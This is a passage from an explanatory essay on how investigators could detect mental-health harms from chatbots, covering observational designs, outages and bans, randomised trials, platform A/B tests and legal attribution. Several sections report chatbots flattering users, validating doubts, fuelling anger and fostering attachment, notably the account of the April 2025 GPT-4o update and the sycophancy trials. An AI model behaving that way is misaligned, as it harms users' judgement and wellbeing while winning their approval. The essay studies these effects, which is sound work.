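
An investigator could compare each person's risk in weeks of heavy chatbot use with their own risk in weeks of light use. This kind of comparison, also used in one of the rofecoxib studies, keeps lasting differences between people from affecting the result.

The design assumes that nothing else changes along with use, which is doubtful for mental health. A breakup might cause both a bad week and a lot of chatting. The design also works best for harm that comes on quickly and then stops. If months of use gradually strengthened a delusion, the risk in a light week would be nearly as high as in a heavy one.

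Investigators can remove some of these changes over time by adding a comparison group. They measure how much users changed and subtract the change in similar non-users, a method called *difference-in-differences*. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to users of the companion chatbot Replika, using their posts on the forum site Reddit from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika community. After matching on earlier behaviour and language, the study had 1,984 Replika users and three comparison groups: people who posted about ordinary chatbots, about voice assistants, and about neither.

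Language suggesting suicidal thoughts was 28% to 52% more common among Replika users, depending on the comparison group, and language suggesting loneliness was 63% to 106% more common. Both also increased significantly more over time among Replika users than in any comparison group. Other results depended on the comparison group. Signs of anxiety were 20% lower among Replika users than among people who posted about voice assistants, but not significantly different from those in the other two groups.

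The consistent results are some evidence of harm, but the method controls only for differences between people that stay constant over time. If people joined a Replika community because they had just lost a partner, their loneliness would have increased anyway. The date of someone's first post is also not the date they began using Replika. The outcomes come from classifiers that label language, so someone who now writes about an AI partner may use more words associated with loneliness without being lonelier.

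### Outages, bans and launches

Confounding is less of a problem when use changes for a reason unrelated to the users, such as a ChatGPT outage that affects everybody at once. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* reports that Lin Pengkai and colleagues at Singapore Management University found eight major outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023. Trading volume fell by roughly 10%, beginning about half an hour after an outage started. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* compared each stock during 21 full outages with the same stock at the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

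These designs suit stock trading because investors react within minutes and the exchanges record every trade. Suicide and psychosis are much harder to study this way. The eight outages lasted about two hours on average. Among 1.2 billion users, we would expect about 25 suicides in two hours, so the number would have to fall by more than half to stand out from chance. Even if we combined eight such outages, it would have to fall by about 20%. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate by 5%, and its effect ended the moment it went offline, the fall would be only 4.8%. An outage might also distress people who rely on the chatbot, which would hide the fall. Moreover, no one has worldwide hourly counts of suicides.

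National bans last longer. On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked it in Italy for about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared Italian software developers' activity before, during and after the ban with that of developers in France and Portugal. The Italians hadn't chosen to stop using ChatGPT, so the usual differences between users and non-users mattered less.

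However, people in Italy could still use AI during the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's models, stayed available. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that developers' output fell sharply but soon recovered, apparently because people found ways around the block. It also found changes in the use of Tor, which hides a user's location.

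Even a perfect ban of that length would provide little evidence about rare outcomes. A country of 60 million people with an average suicide rate would expect about 415 suicides in four weeks, and the number would have to fall by about 14% to be distinguishable from chance variation. If a fifth of background suicides occurred among users, ChatGPT would have to raise their risk by about 80% for the ban to produce such a fall.

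In a staggered launch, a company might introduce a feature in some countries in January and in others in June. An investigator could then check whether outcomes changed first in the countries that got it first. This assumes that the countries would otherwise have followed parallel trends, but national suicide rates often move by several per cent for unrelated reasons, so dozens of small regions would be better than two large countries. The company would also have to choose the launch order without regard to anything that affects health, and people could still reach the feature early through a foreign connection.

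Because ChatGPT became available in most countries at once, researchers could instead compare groups that it was likely to affect more or less. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compared courses in which AI could easily do the students' work with courses in which it couldn't, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A health researcher could similarly compare age groups with high and low chatbot use. But the mental health of young and old people was already changing differently before 2022, so the assumption of parallel trends would be hard to defend.

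### Before and after a new model

Investigators can look for a jump in outcomes when a model is released, but other things tend to change at about the same time. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of mental health harm, most of them involving ChatGPT. Most of the harms began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering to users and also gave ChatGPT a memory that carried over between conversations.

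That timing is suggestive, but the update lasted only about a week, so it can't easily explain six months of cases by itself. The memory feature remained in use, so it could explain more of them. The number of users was also growing, which would produce more reports even if the risk per user stayed the same.

Publicity can also prompt reports of harm, as it did for rofecoxib. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) gives a timeline of model releases, OpenAI's statements and press coverage about emotional use of GPT-4o. Major newspapers wrote about chatbots and delusions in June 2025, in the middle of the period when most of the 185 harms began, so their articles may have prompted some of the reports.

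Changing models can also cause distress, whichever model is safer. Early Signals of Problematic AI Use notes that people may feel rejection or loss when something disrupts an established AI companion. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. If distress rose that month, the new model might be worse, or people might have been grieving for the old one. Waiting a few months would help distinguish these explanations, since grief should fade but a worse model would keep doing harm.

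The investigator also needs to know which version of the model each person used. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) links each review of the companion app Character.AI to the app version available when the user wrote it. This is a sensible approach with public data, but a company can change the model on its servers without releasing a new version of the app.

### Outcomes that AI could not affect

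Investigators can check any of these designs for leftover bias by applying it to an outcome that the chatbot can't have caused. If users still had 4% more cases of appendicitis than non-users after all the adjustments, something other than the chatbot would have to explain the difference, and it might also explain a 5% rise in psychosis.

An even better check is to compare the same people's rates of the same illness before ChatGPT existed. Suppose that in 2021, today's users already had 4% more depression than today's non-users. If they now have 5% more, the chatbot's estimated effect is only about 1%, assuming the original difference would have stayed the same without it.

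For an effect of 1% or 5%, the check itself needs a huge number of cases, because showing that a bias is smaller than 1% takes about as much data as detecting an effect of 1%. The check also works only if the same confounders affect both outcomes. Loneliness could raise the rate of depression among users without affecting appendicitis, so a normal rate of appendicitis would not rule out bias in the depression result.

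### When almost everyone uses a chatbot

Many of these designs need a comparison group of people who don't use chatbots. In Perlis and colleagues' survey, 54.4% of adults said they had never used AI, so that group was still large in spring 2025. As it shrinks, the people left in it become less typical.

Suppose 1% of people are too ill to use a chatbot and have ten times the usual rate of some outcome. If half the population doesn't use chatbots, these people make up 2% of non-users and raise the non-users' rate by 18%. If only 5% of the population doesn't use chatbots, they make up a fifth of non-users and raise the rate by 180%. A harmless chatbot would then seem to cut the risk by almost two-thirds. The comparison is also more affected by chance, since a 95% to 5% split needs more than five times as many people in total as an even split to reach the same precision.

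Chatbots may also affect non-users, who then no longer show what life without chatbots would be like. Tappin gives the example of someone who wants to call a friend, but the friend is busy talking to a bot. If chatbots made everyone a little lonelier, including non-users, comparing users with non-users would show no effect. Only comparisons with an earlier time or a place with fewer chatbots could reveal it, and these have all the problems of national trends.

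If there are too few non-users to compare against, investigators can compare heavy users with light ones. Reverse causation is a particular concern in that comparison, since people may chat more because they feel worse. Investigators can also compare users of different models, or have a company assign model versions to users at random.

### Attributing harm to one model

People often use several chatbots, so harm from one can appear among the users of another. Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 people about AI companions, and 16 of them used more than one companion app. Suppose chatbot A is harmless and chatbot B raises its users' risk by 10%. If 60% of A's users also use B, compared with 20% of other people, A's users will have a relative risk of about 1.04 (1.06 / 1.02). An investigator with data on both chatbots could correct for this by comparing people who use only one of them, but A's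 developer can't see from its own logs who uses B.

One product can also use several models. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites a statement that the system may switch models mid-conversation when the topic becomes sensitive or emotional. A user who had selected GPT-4o could therefore receive the most important replies from another model without realising it. A study that relied on which model people said they used would attribute some of the harm to the wrong model.

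The developer's logs can show which model wrote each reply, but comparing users' outcomes across models can still be misleading. If the system sends all the distressed users to the most careful model, that model's users may have the worst outcomes even if it helps them. Drug researchers call this *confounding by indication*. The strongest drug can look dangerous because the sickest patients often receive it.

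*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) avoids this problem for one narrow question, whether people leave when a chatbot refuses a request. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer it. Kireyev compared near-identical requests in public chat logs, some refused and others answered, and checked whether the user sent another message. To help make the comparison fair, he used a computer-generated measure of each request's meaning and a risk score from a moderation tool.

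Without these adjustments, refusals by the model Koala-13b appeared to reduce the share of users who continued by 21 percentage points. The adjusted estimate was about 3 points and no longer statistically significant. Most of the apparent effect arose because people who made risky requests were less likely to continue, whatever the model replied.

The effect also varied between groups of users. A refusal by GPT-4o reduced continuation by 7.6 points in general traffic but by only 2.9 points in a pool with more risky requests, even though the platform and the fixed model version were the same. Some users who make risky requests try again after a refusal. When GPT-3.5-turbo refused requests in the riskier pool, 78% of users' next non-empty messages repeated or escalated the request. Kireyev concludes that how much a refusal reduces continuation depends partly on the users, so each company has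 to measure it for its own users.

Leaving a conversation isn't a harm in itself, and may be good for some people. But if a harm also varied between groups of users, an estimate from office workers might not apply to teenagers who use the same model through a companion app. A developer would then have to specify which users a relative risk applied to.

The method could in principle show how people respond when a chatbot agrees with a delusion instead of questioning it, as long as the same model sometimes does each. It assumes that the adjustments capture everything about a request that affects both the reply and what the user does next. It also measures only the effect of a single reply on the next message, so studying an illness that develops over months would require separating the effects of thousands of replies, each of which influences what the user says later.

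### Individual cases

Suppose, despite all this, that investigators established a relative risk of 1.05 beyond reasonable dispute. A family might then ask whether the chatbot caused a particular death. The *attributable fraction* is the share of cases among the exposed that are excess cases:

(RR − 1) / RR.

At a relative risk of 1.05, the attributable fraction, which is the share of cases among exposed people that the exposure caused, is 4.8%. Civil courts generally require a claimant to show a probability above 50% that the defendant caused the injury. The attributable fraction passes 50% when the relative risk passes 2, and some courts have treated a relative risk of 2 as the threshold for proof from statistics. Rofecoxib probably caused tens of thousands of serious heart problems in the United States, but the evidence from the APPROVe trial would have fallen just short of that threshold,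 with a relative risk of 1.92 and an attributable fraction of 48%.

Equating "more likely than not" with a relative risk above 2 can understate how many people a product harmed, because the attributable fraction counts only excess cases and a product can also harm people by making them ill sooner. Suppose a chatbot brought every psychotic episode forward by six months. The first ten years would then contain the cases that were due in the first ten and a half, which is 5% more. The relative risk would be 1.05 and the attributable fraction 4.8%, even though the chatbot had affected every patient.

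Prevented cases create a similar gap. In the earlier example of a chatbot that caused 3,080 suicides and prevented 2,000, the attributable fraction is 1%, but the chatbot caused 2.8% of the deaths that occurred.

The relative risk is also an average across users, so it may not apply to a particular claimant. A chatbot that triples the risk for only 1% of its users has, as before, an overall relative risk of 1.02. If a claimant can show that they belong to that 1%, their relative risk is 3 and the attributable fraction is 67%, while the attributable fraction for other users is zero. When the average relative risk is above 2, the same argument can work against a claimant whose own risk rose by less than the average.

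Evidence about an individual case can also change the probability that the chatbot caused it. At a relative risk of 1.05, the odds that the chatbot caused a given case are 1 to 20, if we ignore cases that it only brought forward or prevented. Evidence that is more than 20 times as common in caused cases as in other cases would raise the probability above 50%. Suppose the chat log shows the chatbot encouraging a suicide plan, and such logs exist in 60% of caused cases but only 2% of others. The log is then 30 times as common in caused cases, which raises the probability to 60%. Nobody knows the true percentages, because nobody can identify which cases the chatbot caused, so a court would have to judge how much the log matters.

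A strict threshold also gives companies odd incentives. A company whose chatbot had a relative risk of 1.9 would pay nothing, while one with a relative risk of 2.1 could have to pay for every case, including the 48% that would have occurred anyway. Courts could instead award each family damages in proportion to the attributable fraction. At a relative risk of 1.05, each family would receive 4.8% of full damages. The company's total bill would roughly match the excess harm, but most of the money would go to families whose loss the chatbot hadn't caused, and the families it had harmed would receive very little.

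## What random assignment can and cannot detect

Investigators can avoid confounding by randomly assigning who uses a chatbot or which version each person gets. In the earlier example, 32% of users and 25% of non-users were lonely, and surveying more people would not remove that gap. If a coin toss decides who gets the chatbot, lonely people are equally likely to end up in either group. The share of lonely people will still differ between the groups by chance, typically by about three percentage points with 330 people per group and 0.3 points with 39,000. The same is true of traits that nobody measured, and the standard error already accounts for these chance differences.

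Random assignment doesn't reduce the number of people needed, however. The sample-size formulas already assumed two groups alike apart from the chatbot, so detecting a shift of 0.02 standard deviations (SD) in mood still takes about 39,000 people per group, far more than in any of the trials below.

Readers can calculate a finished trial's minimum detectable effect from its published 95% confidence interval. The interval is 3.92 standard errors wide and the minimum detectable effect is 2.80 standard errors, or about 0.71 times the interval's width.

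### Trials of chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of the 28-day trial by OpenAI and MIT, which 981 people completed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, combining three ways of using ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice). Loneliness was slightly lower with either voice than with text. But every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether chatbots make people lonelier. Loneliness fell a little across all conditions, which Fang and colleagues say could be due to holidays or the season.

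Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 British adults each hold one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight of the nine groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth discussed hobbies. Immediately afterwards, well-being was 0.09 lower in those eight groups than in the hobby group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15), but two to three weeks later the difference had almost disappeared.

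The *Science* study that Tappin discusses is Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In its live experiment, 800 Americans spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On a seven-point scale, those who got the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right (0.81 to 1.26) and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship (0.22 to 0.75).

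Two trials from 2026 lasted longer. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). The sycophantic group ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, although they spent about as much time with other people. In the other trial, Zhao and colleagues had people give up AI for two weeks or one day.

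The table puts the main results in standard deviations. Some of the intervals are calculated from p-values or group sizes.

| Trial | Comparison | Effect in SD (95% interval) | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Neutral voice or text, loneliness | −0.05 (−0.09 to −0.02) | About 0.10 |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Advice or hobbies, well-being at follow-up | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.08 |
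| Cheng and colleagues | Sycophantic or not, willingness to repair | −0.26 (−0.39 to −0.12) | 0.20 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral, social satisfaction | −0.20 (−0.35 to −0.05) | 0.21 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI, loneliness | −0.10 (−0.19 to −0.01) | 0.13 |

The minimum detectable effect of about 0.10 SD for Fang and colleagues accounts for how lonely each person was at the start, which strongly predicted how lonely they were at the end. Without that adjustment, it would be 0.22 SD, with about 327 people using each mode. The published p-values imply 0.05 SD, but that would require starting and final loneliness scores to be almost perfectly correlated, so the p-values may be too small. The analysis also adjusted for daily time spent with the chatbot, which can reintroduce confounding because the assigned mode affected that time. A comparison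 of two single conditions, with about 109 people each, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.38 SD or more.

Luettgau and colleagues' follow-up result doesn't rule out a substantial harm. If a whole population's mood worsened by 0.07 SD, the end of their interval, about 18% more people would cross the diagnostic line in the earlier bell-curve example. The trial also couldn't detect a harm that talking about hobbies with a chatbot would cause just as much. An automated filter replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 participants would have received at least one, so the trial provides little evidence about an unfiltered product.

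Cheng and colleagues found effects large enough to detect with 400 people per group, but they measured them right after one conversation. Their trial would have missed an effect that took weeks to develop, and it can't show whether anyone actually failed to apologise. Tappin points out that, in one experiment, the non-sycophantic model had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from that model making people feel more in the wrong.

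Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD and found one of 0.10 SD, close to the smallest that could have been significant. The true effect could easily be smaller. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. If the extra people who left the one-day group were 0.5 SD less lonely than those who stayed, their absence would account for about 0.07 SD of the effect. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after correcting for dropout, but they could correct only for what they knew about the people who left. Participants also had to accept $40 a week to give up AI, so the people most attached to it may never have joined.

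*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the month-long trials. The researchers altered a language model's internal activity to make it encourage a relationship with the user more or less strongly. 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 had a single conversation. The relationship-seeking versions produced more attachment, including sadness when conversations ended, but a month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. The comparison between daily and single use could have detected a difference of about 0.10 standard deviations, before any adjustment for starting scores.

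*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) followed university students for a semester. Loneliness fell in both groups, slightly faster among students using the AI programme (standardised effect −0.03, p = 0.038). This result is encouraging for a product designed to improve mental health, but it isn't evidence about general chatbots.

These studies cover far too few person-years to detect rare harms. Excluding the semester-long trial, they total about 600 person-years, in which only 0.16 first episodes of psychosis would be expected. If chatbots had multiplied that rate by five, there would still have been a 45% chance of seeing no cases.

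A large sample can also be divided into small comparison groups. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) recruited 10,101 people across nine studies with three conditions each. If all the groups were the same size, each had about 370 people, and a comparison of two groups could detect a difference as small as 0.21 SD.

### Experiments inside platforms

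A company with hundreds of millions of users can run much larger experiments. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the News Feeds of 689,003 randomly chosen users, as Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) describe in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Facebook hid some of the positive posts by friends from one group, some of the negative posts from another, and posts regardless of content from control groups.

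When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about 0.02 SD. With roughly 155,000 people in each group, the experiment could detect effects half that size. So a large platform can detect a shift of 0.02 SD within a week, at least in something it records automatically. But the researchers counted words and did not ask people how they felt, and someone whose friends seem gloomy may write less cheerfully without being less happy.

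Facebook's voting experiment was larger but less precise. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, about 60 million users saw a message that encouraged them to vote and showed which of their friends had done so. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports that the message raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.17. The minimum detectable effect was therefore 0.48 points, larger than the estimated effect.

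Only about 1% of users were in the group that saw no message, and the researchers could check public voting records for only about 6.3 million people, which left roughly 63,000 in the comparison group. Splitting the 6.3 million evenly would have lowered the minimum detectable effect to about 0.1 percentage points. Chatbot companies that keep a small group of users on an old model face the same limit, because the smaller group determines most of the uncertainty.

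Bond and colleagues also estimated that the message produced more votes among the friends of people who saw it than among the people who saw it. Simply comparing people who saw the message with people who didn't misses such indirect effects, and underestimates the effect on those who saw it if their friends are in the comparison group.

Even millions of people may be too few to detect an effect when the outcome varies widely between them. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 advertising experiments, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so an advertiser often couldn't tell a very profitable campaign from one that lost money.

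"The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising" gives a typical example in which customers spend $7 each on average, with a standard deviation of $75 because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. If half of any added sales is profit, an advertisement that costs 14 cents per person earns a 25% return by raising sales by 35 cents per person, or 0.005 standard deviations. Detecting that increase takes about 720,000 people per group. Distinguishing a 25% return from breaking even takes about 18 million per group.

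Suicide is even harder to study. The standard deviation of spending is about ten times the average, but for an event that happens to 9 in 100,000 people a year, the standard deviation is about 105 times the average. Detecting a 5% increase in suicide therefore requires about a hundred times as many people as detecting a 5% increase in spending, or about 70 million per group for a year.

### How developers compare versions

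AI companies run *A/B tests*, in which they give a new version to randomly chosen users and compare them with users of the old one. These tests avoid confounding and can be very large. But Anderson and colleagues note that the tests centre on measures resembling engagement, and that companies rarely observe whether a conversation later helped the user.

Ratings and return visits can be higher for a more harmful model. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the sycophantic model and were more willing to use it again. In an earlier preprint with the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the difference in rated quality was about 9%. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three of their chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. A company that relied on these measures would choose the more harmful model, and a larger test would only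 make it more confident in that choice.

Short tests also overstate how much people will like a new version. In the first session of Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, while sadness at the end of conversations had grown, a sign of attachment that a test lasting a day or two would mostly have missed.

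Once a new version does better in a test, the company normally gives it to everyone, leaving nobody on the old one. Harm can then build up over many updates without any single test detecting it. Suppose a company releases ten updates in a year, each worsening users' mood by 0.005 SD. Detecting one of these changes takes about 630,000 people per group. If the company had kept some users on the original model, it could detect the combined shift of 0.05 SD with about 6,300 per group.

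People on the old version may also feel some effects of the new one through their friends. The company could assign whole towns instead of individuals, but people in the same town tend to resemble each other and experience the same local events. If 1% of the variation in mood lies between towns, and each town has 1,000 participants, the trial needs about 11 times as many people as one that assigns individuals.

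### The GPT-4o update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test that gave the wrong answer about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The update combined several changes, including better memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

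Before the release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. None of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

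OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on 25 April. After watching early use and feedback for two days, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the problem, and on 28 April it started to restore the previous version. OpenAI said that besides flattering people, the update had validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

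A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, since flattery may be part of what users liked. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when A/B results look good. That should help with changes testers can notice, but a model that was only slightly more sycophantic might not bother testers or users.

### A long-term comparison group

To detect a small, slow effect on mood, a company could run a year-long experiment. Suppose it invites a random sample of adult users, and those who agree fill in a mood questionnaire. The company then randomly gives half of the participants its current model and the other half a more cautious one, which agrees less readily and encourages breaks from long conversations. It doesn't tell participants which model they have. Everyone repeats the questionnaire after three, six and twelve months.

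The company could instead compare the current model with an earlier one, which would measure the combined effect of all the updates since. But an earlier model is also worse at ordinary tasks, and frustration with it might affect people's mood. Comparing the current model with a cautious version of itself shows the effect of one kind of behaviour more clearly.

Detecting a difference of 0.02 SD at the end of the year takes 39,000 people per group. Adjusting for each person's starting score multiplies the required number by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the first and last scores. About 25,000 people per group would be enough if the correlation were 0.6. Zhao and colleagues paid participants about $22 for completing all their surveys. At that rate, two groups of 39,000 would cost $1.7 million, which is affordable for a large AI company.

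Dropout would be a bigger problem than cost. In *Living with AI Companions*, only 37% of participants answered again after about a year, and a quarter of those had stopped using chatbots. At that rate, the company would have to enrol about 106,000 people per group to finish with 39,000. Dropout would also bias the result if the two groups lost different kinds of people. If an extra 2% of one group dropped out, and their mood was 1 SD worse than average, the bias would be about 0.02 SD, as large as the effect.

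Some people may also not use the model they were assigned. Someone who finds the cautious version annoying can switch to a competitor, and someone in the other group can ask their model to be more critical. If 60% of the cautious group and 10% of the other group end up with a cautious chatbot, only half of the intended difference between the groups remains, so the average difference in mood falls from 0.02 to 0.01 SD. The required sample size is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so it quadruples.

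| Share of the intended difference that remains | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 100% | 39,000 |
| 80% | 61,000 |
| 50% | 157,000 |
| 25% | 628,000 |

The investigator should compare everyone as assigned, including those who switched. Excluding them would undo the random assignment, because people who give up on a cautious chatbot may be the most attached to being agreed with. The investigator can then estimate the effect on people who actually used the assigned model by dividing the result by the share of the intended difference in use that remained after switching. This doesn't recover the lost power, because the standard error grows by the same factor. Compliance can be high when researchers enforce it. Zhao and colleagues blocked more than 30 AI services in participants' browsers, and 81% of those who finished the two-week condition complied fully.

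A mood survey of this size would be far too small to detect effects on psychosis or suicide. If a company kept 10 million of its 1.2 billion users on the cautious model for a year and compared them with everyone else, the smallest difference it could detect would be about 5% for first episodes of psychosis and 9% for suicide. The company would also need health records for all these users.

### Ethical objections

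One objection is that the company would be experimenting on people's mental health. Akbulut and colleagues measured milder outcomes because they regard it as indefensible to induce real harm in an experiment. But participants who get the current model receive what they would have had anyway, and the company has no reason to think the cautious model is more dangerous. Assigning people to an earlier model is harder to justify if the company believes its newer one is safer. The company would have to apply urgent safety fixes to both models, which could remove part of the difference it wanted to study.

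Facebook didn't specifically ask people to take part in its emotion experiment. The researchers relied on users' acceptance of the site's data policy, and the journal later published an expression of concern about consent. A company can avoid this problem by asking for consent and letting people leave at any time. But as in any study that requires consent, the most susceptible users may be less likely to join. A trial that included only adults would also not measure effects on teenagers.

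Some people object to random assignment itself, even when they would accept either option for everyone. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports this reaction across a series of studies. Companies already change the models that hundreds of millions of people use without knowing how the change affects their mood. Giving the new model to some randomly chosen users first exposes fewer people to any harm and makes it possible to measure that harm.

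A mood survey can also reveal that someone is in danger. The investigators are then ethically obliged to offer help, even though it might prevent some of the harm they are trying to measure. The study should also have an independent board that can stop it early if one group is clearly doing worse. The board would notice a large effect quickly, but a difference of 0.02 SD would become clear only near the end, after participants had been exposed for most of the year. Without the study, all users would have had the same exposure and the effect would have gone undetected.
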